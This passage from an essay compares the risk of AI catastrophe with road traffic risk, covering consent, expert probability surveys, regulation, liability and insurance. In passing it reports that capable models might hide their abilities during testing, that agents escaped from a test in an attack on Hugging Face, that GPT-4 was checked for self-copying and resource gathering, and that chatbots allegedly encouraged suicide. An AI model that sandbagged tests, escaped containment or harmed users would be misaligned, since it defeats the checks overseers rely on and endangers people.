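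Nobody can opt out of a risk of human extinction. Someone who refuses to use AI bears as much of it as someone who uses AI all day, so using it cannot imply consent. Häggström accepts that giving each person a veto would stop most large technical projects, a result Hansson calls a society of stalemates. Häggström instead asks for collective consent, which he thinks would require elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and he saw neither condition met in 2025.

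He cites American and British polls as evidence that a silent majority in the West wants to slow the race towards superintelligence. Polls are better evidence than the absence of protest, which people often mistake for consent to road deaths. But "slow down" could mean anything from a month of extra testing to a ban, and respondents may not have considered what they would give up. A majority in two countries also cannot consent for the rest of the world. At most, these polls make it harder for a company to claim that the public has already agreed.

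Decker thinks that everyone alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Many people might, but someone who would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of death could reasonably refuse 1 in 10. A company also cannot offer immortality in return, because it does not know whether its models will lead to it. A patient can choose a dangerous operation without endangering anyone else, but people who would accept the risk from AI cannot take it without imposing it on those who refuse.

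### Estimates without accidents

Road safety researchers can count deaths, but no AI catastrophe has yet happened, so estimates of its probability are judgements. Saeri and colleagues collected such judgements from 272 experts in 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. All three rounds were completed by 214 of the experts. Experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk's severity.

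For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to estimate how likely each level was in the five years to September 2030. They did this twice, first assuming that organisations and governments would continue as they were, then assuming that they would add practical, cost-effective safety measures. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for four of the risks. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, which could cause mass harm through misuse or malfunction.

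| Risk | Existing practices | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

With existing practices, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a probability of at least 10 per cent. Even with practical measures, they gave every risk at least 5 per cent. These figures cannot be added together, because one disaster could belong to several categories.

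In the survey, "catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage to something like democracy. Road traffic meets that definition every year. It killed about 1.16 million people in 2025. The survey therefore does not show that AI is likely to kill more people than cars by 2030.

Forecasting tournaments that used a much stricter definition, at least 800 million deaths, estimated the chance at 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, according to Saeri and colleagues. If such an event killed exactly 800 million people, the expected number of deaths would be between 80,000 and 2.8 million, fewer than traffic causes in three years. But Saeri and colleagues also cite a tournament estimate of roughly a 3 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction this century, which is about three times the average person's chance of dying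 in traffic over 70 years.

All these figures are much less reliable than road statistics. Two recent estimates of world road deaths, for different years, differ by about 15 per cent, while the highest tournament estimate for 2030 is 35 times the lowest. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do, and that people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer such a survey.

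People also disagree about how much risk would be acceptable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept an extinction risk of up to 2 per cent, because he hopes that AI would protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98^35, or about 49 per cent. The tiny risks of single road journeys also add up to many deaths, but a town can count those deaths and lower the speed limit.

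Tests could in principle replace accident records. Häggström doubts that present tests can, because developers cannot try every situation a model will encounter, and a capable model might hide its abilities. Testing can also be dangerous, as the events of 2026 confirmed a year after he wrote. He compares OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 with a study physicists made before the first nuclear explosion. The physicists thought the bomb was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere but wanted further work on the question. OpenAI thought GPT-4 probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources, and also called for more research, but in both cases the people in charge went ahead.

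The uncertainty could be a reason for either patience or precaution. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) accept that scientists have reached no consensus on the probability of extinction, but argue that international law still obliges states to act, because the precautionary principle and the right to life do not allow governments to wait for certainty about an irreversible harm. This argument leaves open how strict a government should be, but it means that a company cannot defend an untested risk merely by pointing out that nobody has proved it to be large.

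### Rules for developers

Governments have begun to regulate the most capable models. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the EU's AI Act treats systems with high-risk uses, such as policing or education, separately from general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". Under the Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious systemic risk or withdraw the model, and can fine it for refusing. Druzin and colleagues object that the Act does not directly address the risk of extinction, though the power to have a model withdrawn could still help against it.

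In the United States, California's frontier AI law requires developers to disclose their precautions against severe misuse, and New York's RAISE Act will require the same from January 2027. The governor of California vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. Since 2023, leading companies have also made voluntary promises at the White House, such as testing their models for misuse. Ramakrishnan calls regulation before harm occurs "anemic" and wants the government or neutral experts to have the power to check the companies' safety work.

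None of these laws requires a company to get a licence before it trains a new model, although people need one to drive. The laws also don't bind every developer who could cause a catastrophe. A speed limit protects people on the street where it applies, but an AI disaster that began in one country could kill people in all the others, so a street vendor in Addis Ababa depends on rules made in Brussels and Sacramento, where she has no vote.

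### Who would pay

American courts would probably treat most injuries caused by AI under ordinary negligence law, which requires the victim to show that the developer was careless. Several legal scholars want strict liability instead. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier development to blasting with dynamite, which is uncommon and dangerous even when people do it carefully. In *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, Henson (2024) points out that developers admit they do not know what their systems can do. Porcaro adds that under strict liability, judges would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a field that changes every few months.

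Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because strict liability would make developers pay for all the harm they cause, though they receive only part of the benefit. They might then withdraw useful medical models, as some manufacturers probably stopped making vaccines for this reason. To help victims, he would let a jury infer that the developer was careless when a chatbot clearly malfunctions, for instance by encouraging a user to kill himself. This seems a sensible compromise for many smaller harms, but it is less suitable for an outsider who gains nothing from the model and would have to bear the loss whenever the developer could show that it had been careful.

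Ramakrishnan also sees a legal obstacle to strict liability. Under an influential summary of American law, an activity in common use cannot count as abnormally dangerous, and dangerous models may soon be common. Common use is a fair sign of reciprocal risk in driving, because most adults who are exposed to cars also drive them, but it would be a poor sign in AI. If the number of companies building dangerous models rose from five to fifty, the public would face more danger and still impose none in return, so Fletcher would have no reason to relax strict liability.

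Another weakness of liability, Ramakrishnan argues, is that the fear of lawsuits may discourage AI companies from looking for dangers in their models or disclosing what they find. This is one of his main reasons for wanting regulation as well. The problem matters less on the roads, where the police investigate crashes, than in AI, where the public learns about the dangers of new models largely from the companies that build them.

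Insurance already covers some of the smaller harms. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), brokers generally expect existing policies to respond to most or all of the AI losses seen so far, but catastrophic risks are "another story". *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Some insurers now advertise cover for errors by AI models or for fraud using faked videos, while others have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. The comparison relies mostly on public descriptions, so it does not show which claims insurers would pay.

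Leung and colleagues single out as new the problem that thousands of firms build their products on the same few models, so one fault could lead to claims from many of them at once, as in the town where every car had the same brake part. Insurers can pay for separate accidents because most customers do not have one in a given year, but they cannot rely on this when a single mistake affects a large share of their customers.

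A government could require developers to buy insurance and could promise to pay claims above some limit. That might work for a cyberattack that closed hospitals for a week. After a disaster that killed a tenth of the world's population, the survivors would need food and medicine more than money, and the developers and insurers might no longer exist.

### The comparison with early motoring

Someone might object that this holds AI to a standard that cars did not meet at first. Early motorists had few effective rules and little insurance, and a society that had waited for both before allowing cars might never have learned how to design either.

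Early motoring had rules, though they were hard to enforce. Parents whose children were killed by cars had a legitimate complaint, even though later generations gained from cars. If AI today resembles motoring in 1920, the people it endangers may have a similar complaint.

The objection is more persuasive for smaller harms. Some bereaved families have sued developers over chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide, and several companies now watch for signs of distress in users. Legislators could require insurance, public accident reports and permits for the most dangerous uses. As records accumulated, they could tighten rules that were too weak and drop those that did little good, as they have done for roads. A developer could also withdraw a faulty model from its own service, though it could not recall every copy of an open model.

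With catastrophic risk, developers would have to learn from near misses instead. Companies learned from the attack on Hugging Face, in which nobody died, that agents could escape from a test. But other people benefit only if the company notices what happened and reports it. The lessons may also go out of date quickly. Engineers who study a crash can expect next year's cars to behave much like this year's, whereas the next AI model may be able to escape in ways the last one could not.
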